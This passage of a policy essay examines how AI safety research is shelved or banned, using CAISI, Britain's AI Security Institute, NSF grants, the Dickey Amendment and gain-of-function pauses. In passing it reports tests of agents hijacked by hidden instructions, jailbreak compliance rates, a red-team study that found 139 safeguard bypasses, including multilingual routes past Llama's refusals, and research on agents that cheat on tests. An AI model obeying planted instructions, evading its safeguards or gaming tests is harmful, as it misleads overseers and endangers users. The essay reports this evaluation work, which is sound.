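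But the slides also describe substantial safety research. CAISI built an imitation of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent working in it. It wrote a program that searches for stronger attacks by repeatedly improving earlier ones, because ordinary tests often make models look safer than they are. It also published research on agents that cheat on tests. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some before the models were released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

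The DeepSeek evaluation shows how security testing and competition can overlap. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, but Lutnick also presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". They do not show that the American models are safe enough.

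Security testing may have grown under the new remit, but this is uncertain because the total of 40 evaluations is not broken down by year. It is also unclear what has happened to work on social harm. In March 2026, NIST still listed its separate programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, but the slides give no figures for its staff or budget.

### Research that stayed inside the government

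The same NIST programme had already completed a study that NIST did not publish. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. Llama, for example, could be led to explain how to join terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

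If this is right, NIST shelved the report because officials guessed that their next leaders would dislike it, before those leaders had asked for anything. Trump's Action Plan later called for the same sort of testing. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too, so Trump's election probably doesn't fully explain the decision. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

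In June 2026, White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. The Journal did not name its sources. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly but said that the whole administration was working closely together.

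The instruction applied to CAISI's assessments in general. Security can be a good reason to withhold a report, since a hacker could learn from it which model is most useful or which safeguards are easiest to get around. But a narrower rule would have let the centre publish its overall findings and leave out the details that could help an attacker.

CAISI kept publishing some work. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. NIST has since listed guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents while AI systems are being trained and tested. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore slightly too strong. But members of Congress had begun asking in August why its safety reports had suddenly stopped.

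The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only just realised where he used to work. Chris Fall succeeded Burns and left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

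By October the centre was called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". That month The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

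Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The Associated Press gives no example of altered findings, but with less published, outsiders would also find it harder to notice one.

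### Ten million dollars a year

The American centre's budget has changed much less than its name.

| Name | In use | Main official emphasis | Yearly appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | 2023 to June 2025 | Safe and trustworthy AI | $10 million |
| CAISI | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | National security, standards and competition | $10 million |
| CAISSI | From autumn 2026 | Almost the same as CAISI's | $10 million |

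Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The government has not cut the centre's $10 million in funding since last year, but inflation has reduced what that money buys, while the number of capable models and the list of official tasks have grown. A tester who spends a week comparing American and Chinese models has a week less to study how an agent escapes control.

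Officials and their critics largely agree that CAISI needs more money. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", and explained that the people it needs can earn much more at private companies. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity.

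The House science committee had unanimously approved a bill in June that would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount as an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre would need. Transformer gives a different reason, that House rules capped the bill at $20 million. A budget can therefore stay low even when the president's science adviser and leading members of both parties want to raise it.

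### The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants

On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at American universities, said in a statement of priorities that it would not support research that aimed to combat misinformation and could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. At about the same time it began cancelling existing grants, including some on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion, and within a few months it had cancelled well over 1,000. In July hundreds of employees at NSF and the space agency NASA signed letters protesting against changes under Trump, according to AIP (2025).

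There seems to be no official count of how many of these grants concerned AI safety, fairness or misinformation. An unofficial count would depend heavily on definitions. A project that trains a model to detect false medical claims uses AI and concerns misinformation, but it is AI safety research only if the false claims come from AI or the project studies harm caused by AI. Searching grant titles for "AI" and "misinformation" would count it either way and miss a fairness project titled "machine learning in hiring".

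NSF also had a programme specifically for AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It announced the $20 million programme, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, in 2023 and held grant competitions that year and the next. Research grants usually last a few years, so without another competition the programme would run out of active projects around 2027, even if NSF had cancelled none.

The government says it is protecting free speech, while many of the researchers say they were studying how false claims spread and were not censoring anyone. NSF could have investigated grant by grant whether a project led to the removal of lawful speech, but it is a question of values whether the government should pay for research that might help a website decide what to remove.

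### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would address chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement says it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

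Fortune wrote that the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, but the announcement does not mention disinformation.

Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI had become clearly more capable in areas relevant to national security over the previous 18 months, and that the decision matched what the public expected of such an institute. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on".

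Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" and accused the government of downgrading its safety and ethics standards, according to UKTN (2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was also "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute (2025) was worried instead about the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that the most advanced models have security weaknesses that could threaten national security.

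Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", but his critics believed it was giving up some of that work. The institute could settle this by publishing how many people worked on bias before and after February 2025. If almost nobody did before then, Kyle was right and the main change was to the name. If a team did, it would still be unclear whether the department moved the work or dropped it.

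The Fairness Innovation Challenge is only a partial answer, because it supports the development of solutions to bias, whereas the institute tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers. Kyle's letter does not state the other programmes' staffing or funding, or whether they would get comparable access to models.

The renamed institute's remit still includes more speculative dangers, such as the loss of human control over AI, which many safety researchers consider the most serious danger. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this possibility.

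The institute is also much better funded than its American counterpart. The Associated Press's ratio of about eight to one implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer, counting the American loan, reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money, or a little under $90 million, and more than three times as many staff. The two budget figures are fairly close. They do not show whether the British budget rose or fell after the renaming, but with a budget of this size it is hard to argue that the government was quietly winding the institute down.

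According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the British testers found more, but secrecy could explain some of the difference, because CAISI's agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is not entirely neutral about whether such institutes should grow.

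### The Alan Turing Institute

The British government has less direct control over the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Turing is a charity with its own trustees, but it depends heavily on public money, including a five-year government grant of £100 million. In July 2025 Kyle told its chair, Doug Gurr, in a letter that the institute should prioritise defence and national security. He also suggested that it needed new leadership for this, and said the government could review its long-term funding.

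Before Kyle's letter, the Turing had already begun to cut projects in its own reorganisation. It planned to stop some work on online safety, health inequality and housing, and had told about 50 employees that they might lose their jobs. The letter cannot have caused these decisions, although managers may have expected the change of priorities. Many staff had also lost confidence in the institute's leaders months earlier, partly because of how they were handling the reorganisation.

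In August a group of employees complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, and warned that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its money. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September that she would step down. Her departure gave the minister at least part of what he had asked for, but staff had also wanted change.

Unlike the AI Security Institute, the Turing kept its name while the government pressed it to change its research topics. The threat to its grant could influence the trustees even if the government never carried it out, because they would have to plan future projects without knowing whether they would have the money. The effect on safety research depends on what replaced the old projects. A team that moved from harmful content online to protecting military AI from attack would still be doing safety research, but for different people. If it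 moved to making military AI more capable, it would no longer be doing safety research.

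## How shelving differs from a formal ban

Few of the decisions described so far were based on a written ban. The National Science Foundation's refusal to support some research on misinformation probably came closest. Two other fields of American science have much clearer examples. In 1996 Congress restricted how a health agency could use money that had paid for firearms research. The government has also twice stopped funding gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or other pathogen more harmful or better at spreading.

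### The Dickey Amendment

By the 1990s, researchers were finding correlations between access to guns and gun violence, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal spending bill contains money for gun related research* (2019). The National Rifle Association lobbied Congress to respond. Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, then added a condition to the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. None of the CDC's money for injury prevention could "be used to advocate or promote gun control". Dickey said the agency's earlier recommendations showed "an emotional antigun agenda".

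The condition bars the CDC from campaigning for gun control but does not mention research. The agency's scientists could still count shootings or test whether locked gun cabinets prevent suicides.

But Congress also targeted the CDC's funding. The agency had reportedly spent $2.6 million on gun violence research the year before, and an early version of the bill would have cut that amount from its budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019). The final act left the total unchanged, but in the accompanying report Congress assigned $2.6 million to the study of traumatic brain injuries. Instructions in such a report are not legally binding unless the act incorporates them, so the CDC could have ignored this one, at the risk of angering the committees that set its budget.

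CDC officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had read the amendment as a ban on advocacy, not on research. They cut back their firearms research anyway, because they had lost the $2.6 million and had learned that further cuts could follow if the research continued. According to the Center for American Progress (2018), a think tank that favours gun control, the CDC's annual funding for this research fell by 96 percent. If it started from $2.6 million, about $100,000 a year was left.

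Another agency's experience supports the CDC's account, though an agency has some reason to blame Congress for its own caution. In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to the whole health department, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of American medical research. NIH told the GAO that it still supported a broad range of research on preventing violence, including firearm safety. The same wording had quite different effects on the two agencies, which suggests that the CDC's fear of losing money mattered more than the wording itself.

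It is less clear how much research the country lost. Lott (2019), an economist who opposes gun control, told a House committee that federal funding had declined but that firearms research had stayed level or increased. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, a count of publications, instead shows a decline that began in the late 1990s or early 2000s and lasted about ten years. Other funders made up some of the loss. The Justice Department's research arm kept paying for studies throughout, and New Jersey set aside $2 million in 2018.

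Attempts to clarify the wording achieved little by themselves. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* reports that President Obama directed the CDC to study the causes of gun violence in January 2013, and that NIH then funded three studies explicitly about firearm injuries. In March 2018 Congress acknowledged, in a statement accompanying a spending act, that the health secretary considered the CDC free to do such research, but researchers told PolitiFact that this was not a repeal. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University was not "particularly optimistic that anything will change", according to MPR News' *Proposed budget allows CDC to study gun violence, researchers skeptical* (2018). He said the CDC would study only uncontroversial measures, such as mediating disputes between gangs.

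The research recovered when Congress funded it in December 2019, while keeping Dickey's restriction. From 2020 to 2022, the CDC awarded an average of $16.3 million a year for research on preventing firearm injuries, and NIH awarded $33.5 million, according to Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. They warn that this funding is precarious because of recent proposals to eliminate it.

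### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2011 two research groups made a variant of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics thought such experiments were too dangerous, and their case grew stronger in 2014 after safety failures at several government laboratories, including one involving anthrax. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding for this kind of research.

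The pause applied to new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The U.S. Government specified in a Q&A that this covered any influenza virus, not only the most dangerous strains. Scientists could continue studying natural strains unless they expected their tests to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. The government also asked researchers already doing such experiments to "voluntarily pause", whether or not they had federal money, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*.

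The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. Agency heads could make exceptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and NIH later let some of the projects resume. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told NPR that he would start no new experiments and would consult NIH about those already under way.

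From the start, officials said the pause would give them time to assess the risks and write a better policy for funding decisions. NIH lifted it after three years and two months, on 19 December 2017, when the health department published that policy. Under the new rules, an independent panel had to assess the safety, benefits, risks and ethics of the most dangerous proposals before the department would consider them, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017).

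### The 2025 order

President Trump restricted gain-of-function research again on 5 May 2025, one day before another oversight policy was due to take effect. His executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

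In the meantime, NIH had to decide which projects to stop. The order defined dangerous research by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment, and covered only work that could have significant consequences for society. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) ended support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. NIH would not consider requests for exceptions.

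Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then removed those they judged did not meet the definition. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reports that Memoli wrote to the White House flagging 172 more awards for possible suspension. The group counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, 12 of them flagged under the category that includes resistance to treatment. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that some of the suspended research was essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

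The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund "potential" cases if an independent review body finds that they do not meet the definition of such research. The reviewers should normally answer within 90 days and must publish a yearly report. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded experiments, and banning them would need further legislation.

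Researchers whose projects NIH had flagged could not restart them when the policy came out. The pause continues until NIH sets its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the pause in early September 2026. Guidance was due by about 17 November, but the pause does not appear to have ended since.

### Six differences

A formal ban has a written text that people can read and dispute. The Dickey Amendment does not prohibit research, as anyone who reads it can see, and lawyers can argue about what "promote" means. A DeepMind researcher who never gets an answer about a paper has no rule to cite. However, a written change is not always a ban. NIST's revised agreement with its partners removed AI safety from the expected skills but did not forbid anything.

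Unlike shelving, a formal ban has a known start date. Anyone can compare the grants made before and after the gain-of-function pause began, for example. If OpenAI's compute pledge ever stopped guiding its executives' decisions, nobody can say when that happened.

A formal ban comes from a named authority, so voters, reporters and judges know whom to question. Congress passed Dickey's restriction, and Memoli ordered the full list of projects paused. When a safety team's work is shelved because several managers each declined to give it chips, each manager can say that somebody else set the budget.

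A formal ban has a written scope, though its clarity depends on the drafting. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, so a scientist studying Ebola knew it did not apply to her. Under the 2025 order, NIH staff and the agency's deputy director disagreed about which projects to pause. Researchers can only guess the scope of an informal refusal, and they may avoid far more than the person who refused had in mind.

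A formal ban can leave people more ways to appeal than shelving does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the CDC could have asked the GAO in advance whether a study would break the Dickey Amendment. A formal ban does not guarantee such a route, and in 2025 NIH refused all requests for exceptions. But the people affected could still write an open letter about the published rule or ask Congress to change it. Someone whose project a company has shelved usually has to appeal to the managers who shelved it.

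A formal ban comes with a way to end it. Dickey's restriction expires every year unless Congress renews it. The Tiahrt Amendments, a set of restrictions on federal gun records that began in 2003, stay in force until Congress repeals them. Officials tied the end of the 2014 pause to a new policy, and lifted the pause when they had one. Shelving has no expiry date, but a funder can end it without a vote, as Good Ventures did when it reopened digital minds to funding.

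### Which does more damage?

A ban can do more damage than shelving if it is broad, lasts a long time and covers everyone able to do the research, but shelving can do more if it spreads quietly or never ends. In a field with ten projects, for example, a ban that stops all ten for three years would lose 30 project-years of work. If one company shelves two of the projects and managers elsewhere respond by dropping three more, the loss also reaches 30 project-years after six years, and it may keep growing because the shelving has no end date.

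Other funders can also see what research a public ban has left unfunded. New Jersey's legislators could put money into gun research because it was widely known that the CDC had stopped paying for most of it. But a foundation can't replace a project if it doesn't know that a company dropped it.

Even a foundation that knows a developer has shelved a study may be unable to help. A university can study gun deaths with state money, but some studies of chatbots need data that only the developer holds. Shelving such a study stops the research almost as completely as a law could, and other companies' safety teams can't take it over.

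The Dickey Amendment was perhaps the worst combination, a narrow text with a wide and lasting effect. Some of the damage outlasted the funding shortage. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* says the long gap in funding left data on gun violence "disordered and highly segmented" and suited only to narrow studies. But most of this harm came from budgets and fear, so it is evidence for the power of shelving as much as of bans.

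By comparison, the 2014 pause was mild. Some virologists lost three years, a long time for a doctoral student, but they knew what they could still study and what had to happen before funding resumed. The 2025 order has probably been harder on researchers because NIH applied it so broadly and the replacement policy came so late. A ban with a vague scope and no working appeal loses most of its advantages over shelving.

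How much a lost project matters also depends on what it was. Stopping an experiment that could start a pandemic may do more good than harm, and critics of such experiments would count the 21 halted studies as a success. Stopping an AI safety project may also do more good than harm if the project would mainly have taught people how to misuse a model.

### Terms of service

Outside researchers who test a company's AI model have to accept the company's terms of service, which it can enforce by closing their accounts. These terms commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers looking for jailbreaks have to try to do so. The terms can therefore amount to a formal ban on safety research, even if the lawyers who drafted them meant only to stop criminals.

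The company may let the research continue for years and then close one researcher's account. She knows from the contract that the company had the right to do this, but she can't easily tell whether it was enforcing the rule routinely or reacting to what she had found. Either way, she can't finish her tests. Her colleagues may then choose a different model or a safer question, much as the CDC moved away from research that its restriction did not cover.

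*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, companies would protect researchers from legal action if they tested models in good faith and in the public interest, and followed established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, companies would not close these researchers' accounts.

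Longpre and colleagues' most important condition was that a company should not have "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise a company embarrassed by a result could decide afterwards that the researcher had broken the rules. In effect, they were asking for a clearer scope and an independent judge, two of the features that make a formal ban easier to tolerate.

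Since then, the most visible change has been that OpenAI and Anthropic have invited some outside organisations to evaluate their safety work. These organisations get far more access than a safe harbour would give. But the company chooses whom to invite, and a university researcher without an invitation still depends on the terms of service. Meta and Anthropic may have improved their terms since 2024. The thing to check in any new version is who decides what counts as good faith.

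### If the research isn't done either way

The difference between shelving and a ban does not matter to someone harmed by a flaw that nobody studied, because the research is missing whether a manager or a legislator stopped it. A patient misled by a chatbot, for example, is no better off because the relevant study was shelved rather than banned.

The distinction matters to people who want the research done, because they need to know what to change. Many believed the Dickey Amendment had banned gun research, and for years much of the effort to revive that research went into clarifying what the amendment meant. Obama's directive and the 2018 statement both said, more or less, that the CDC was free to do the research, which the CDC says it had known all along. The agency needed money and some assurance that Congress would not punish it for using the money this way.

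Calling every case a ban also makes the accusation easy to deny. If critics accuse Google of banning safety papers, the company can point to the ones it has published. It would find it harder to answer if they asked how many safety papers had waited more than six months for approval.

A single case can involve both a formal ban and shelving. In 1996 Congress banned the CDC from advocating gun control, and the CDC then shelved a much wider range of research that the ban did not cover. Even if Congress had repealed the ban, that research might well have stayed shelved without new money.

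## How publication norms affect what outsiders can see

Anyone can read a ban, but when an organisation shelves research, outsiders usually have to infer it from a gap in the published record. What they can infer depends on how much the organisation normally publishes.

### Two laboratories drop the same project

Suppose two laboratories each have five people working on a way to detect when a model is lying. Both drop the project in the same January without announcing it. One laboratory publishes its research openly, so an active project there has a 90 percent chance of producing a publication in any given year. The other keeps its research private by default, so the chance there is 10 percent.

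An outsider who follows both projects initially assumes a 20 percent chance that each has been dropped, then hears nothing about either for a year. Out of 100 such projects at the open laboratory, 20 would be silent because they had ended, and 8 of the 80 active ones would be silent by chance. Silence therefore raises the probability that the project has ended from 20 percent to 71 percent (20 in 28). At the closed laboratory, 72 of the 80 active projects would also be silent, so the probability rises only to 22 percent (20 in 92).

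| | Open laboratory | Closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After one silent year | 71% | 22% |
| After two silent years | 96% | 24% |
| After ten silent years | Almost 100% | 42% |

After ten years without a word, the outsider should still think the closed laboratory's project is more likely to be running than not.

If the open laboratory dropped the project, people who used its papers would probably ask why, and its managers would need an answer, whereas the closed laboratory's managers could drop it without anyone asking. Managers who have to make cuts may well prefer to cut a project that nobody outside has heard of, so publishing gives a research team a little protection.

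Outsiders can also be misled if they don't notice that a laboratory's publishing habits have changed. If the open laboratory had kept the project but tightened its publication rules that January, the outsider would still conclude that the project had probably ended. Google DeepMind has reportedly tightened its rules, so a later drop in its safety papers could mean either less research or slower approval.

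### What counting papers reveals

Strauss and colleagues studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. They took most of the papers from OpenAlex, a public database, and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Using an OpenAI model, they classified 795 university papers and 383 company papers as safety and reliability research.

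Strauss and colleagues put safety at 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution. These totals are not evidence that companies neglect safety. The researchers did find differences in particular subjects when they searched titles and abstracts for related words.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
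|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Overall, universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. The companies came closest to matching the universities on false statements and coding errors, perhaps because customers quickly notice when a chatbot gets things wrong.

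The number of papers counted for each subject depends on the search words. For behaviour, these include "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", so the count would leave out a paper on emotional dependence that used none of the listed words in its title or abstract. The database also has gaps. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to lack the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

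*Whose Safety?* used a different sample, 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, and identified 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Over that period, interpretability lost share, and so did agent foundations, the theory of how a system can reason and pursue goals.

Multiplying the shares by the totals gives approximate numbers of papers.

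| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and related work | 19 papers (55.9%) | 417 papers (32.5%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | 8 papers (0.6%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Interpretability's share fell by more than a third even though its output grew more than twentyfold. *Whose Safety?* describes agent foundations as having almost disappeared, which is true only of its share. The field had about as many conference papers in 2025 as in 2020, but would have needed about 226 to keep its old share. The early shares are also unstable, as *Whose Safety?* warns, because a single paper made up about 3 percent of the 2020 total.

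Estimates of how much safety research is published also depend on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller, who had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, used a broader definition that included making ordinary systems more robust. *Whose Safety?* matched 1,882 of the papers they called safety research to papers in its own sample, and classified only 27 percent of those as safety.

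Neither count shows whether research is missing because nobody did it or because nobody published it. The six company papers on persuasion and similar behaviour could be all the research the five companies did on the subject in five years, or a tenth of it.

The counts also leave out some research that companies did publish. *Whose Safety?* excludes preprints (papers posted online before peer review), workshop papers and industry reports, while Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards. In six years of conference papers, *Whose Safety?* found only 11 mainly about testing models for dangerous abilities. Developers often report such tests in system cards, so the 11 papers are a poor measure of how much testing they do.

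Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that new safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts instead of going through traditional peer review. They therefore added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection. A count of conference papers would not include DeepMind's forum post about sparse autoencoders, although it is one of the clearest public records of a safety project losing priority.

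Tracking one company's output over time is probably more informative than comparing companies with different publication habits. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI publications generally fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have been withholding research from competitors, and that it had also changed from a pure research laboratory into one that develops a product, Gemini. The fall in papers is consistent with both explanations, although the first implies that the research continued in private and the second that some of it may have stopped.

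### A closed research programme that failed

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, began a new research programme to find a way to build AI that would be easier to understand and direct than systems made with today's training methods. The following year it adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

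MIRI said openly that it expected the policy to make recruiting and assessing researchers harder, reduce useful criticism from outside, and involve some expense in keeping secrets. Other safety researchers would not be able to build on its insights as they emerged, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but it now thought it could accept them, partly because it had more funding.

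At the end of 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

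Outsiders therefore learned roughly what the programme was for, when it began and that its leaders had given up on it, but not which methods the researchers had tried or how those methods had failed. Soares himself was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Another group might succeed with the same idea if the execution was at fault, but it would first have to come up with the idea independently. If the theory was wrong, another group could spend years repeating the mistake.

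Someone who counted MIRI's 2020 papers would have seen a busy organisation, with no sign that its largest programme had failed. Its researchers published new theoretical work that year on subjects including agents and reasoning under uncertainty, but MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

MIRI's donors seem to have accepted its secrecy, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. But an organisation that depends on donations has some reason to tell the public when its plans fail, while companies have less reason because they don't need donors. Even so, MIRI published no strategy update between its 2020 report and 2024.

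### The case for secrecy

Some safety research is dangerous to publish. A team that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to find out which questions get useful answers, and a full account of its results could serve as instructions. A paper on a new jailbreak can also help attackers before other developers have fixed the weakness. A laboratory that withholds a paper can still release it later if it proves harmless, but publication can't be undone.

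Research that is dangerous only because of where it might lead is harder to judge. MIRI worried that a good theory of how to direct an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones. Its example was probability theory, which is not enough on its own to build a system that recognises cats in photographs but was central to developing such systems. These uses may take years to appear, and the person who proves a theorem may be unable to foresee them. On this view, a laboratory should wait a long time before publishing even when nobody can name a specific danger.

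MIRI did not think all safety research risked speeding up AI development. It compared some of this research to interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation and so makes computers more trustworthy but not faster. MIRI wanted to spread results of this kind as widely as possible, but it couldn't always tell in advance whether its research would produce them.

The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding promising ideas that they had not yet checked for danger. In MIRI meetings that everyone had agreed to keep private, people reported thinking more freely and exploring more widely. MIRI compared its unfinished work to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Because MIRI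 believed time was short, it preferred doing more research to explaining half-formed ideas.

A company also worries that publishing will help its competitors. This worry is partly about profit, as at Google DeepMind, but it can also be about safety. If the most careful developer publishes a method that makes models both safer and more capable, a careless rival may use it to catch up without taking the same precautions.

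These are strong reasons to keep some results private, at least for a while, but weaker reasons to hide that a project exists or has ended. News that five people have stopped studying biological risks would not help a terrorist, and researchers can think freely in private even if outsiders know about their project. MIRI, for example, announced its programme, described its general aims and reported its failure without releasing the technical details.

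A laboratory could publish a similar list once a year. For each safety project above a certain size, it would give the general subject, start date, number of people and whether the work was continuing. If a project had ended, the laboratory would state whether the method had failed, another team had taken over the work, or the company had needed the resources elsewhere.

Publicly listing research projects would still reveal some information to rivals. If a well-funded laboratory starts a project, they may conclude that the idea is promising, and if it stops one, they may avoid a dead end without having to explore it themselves. The laboratory could reveal less by using broad categories and waiting six months or a year before listing anything. For the few projects whose existence is sensitive, it could give the details only to an outside auditor.

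Honesty would be harder to ensure. Managers would choose the reason given for ending a project, and few would want to admit that they had given it too little compute. Letting the project's lead researcher add a sentence to the same entry without the managers' approval would help. Companies could also describe projects so vaguely, as "model behaviour research" for example, that they could list them as continuing indefinitely whatever the staff were working on.

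### Lessons from drug trials

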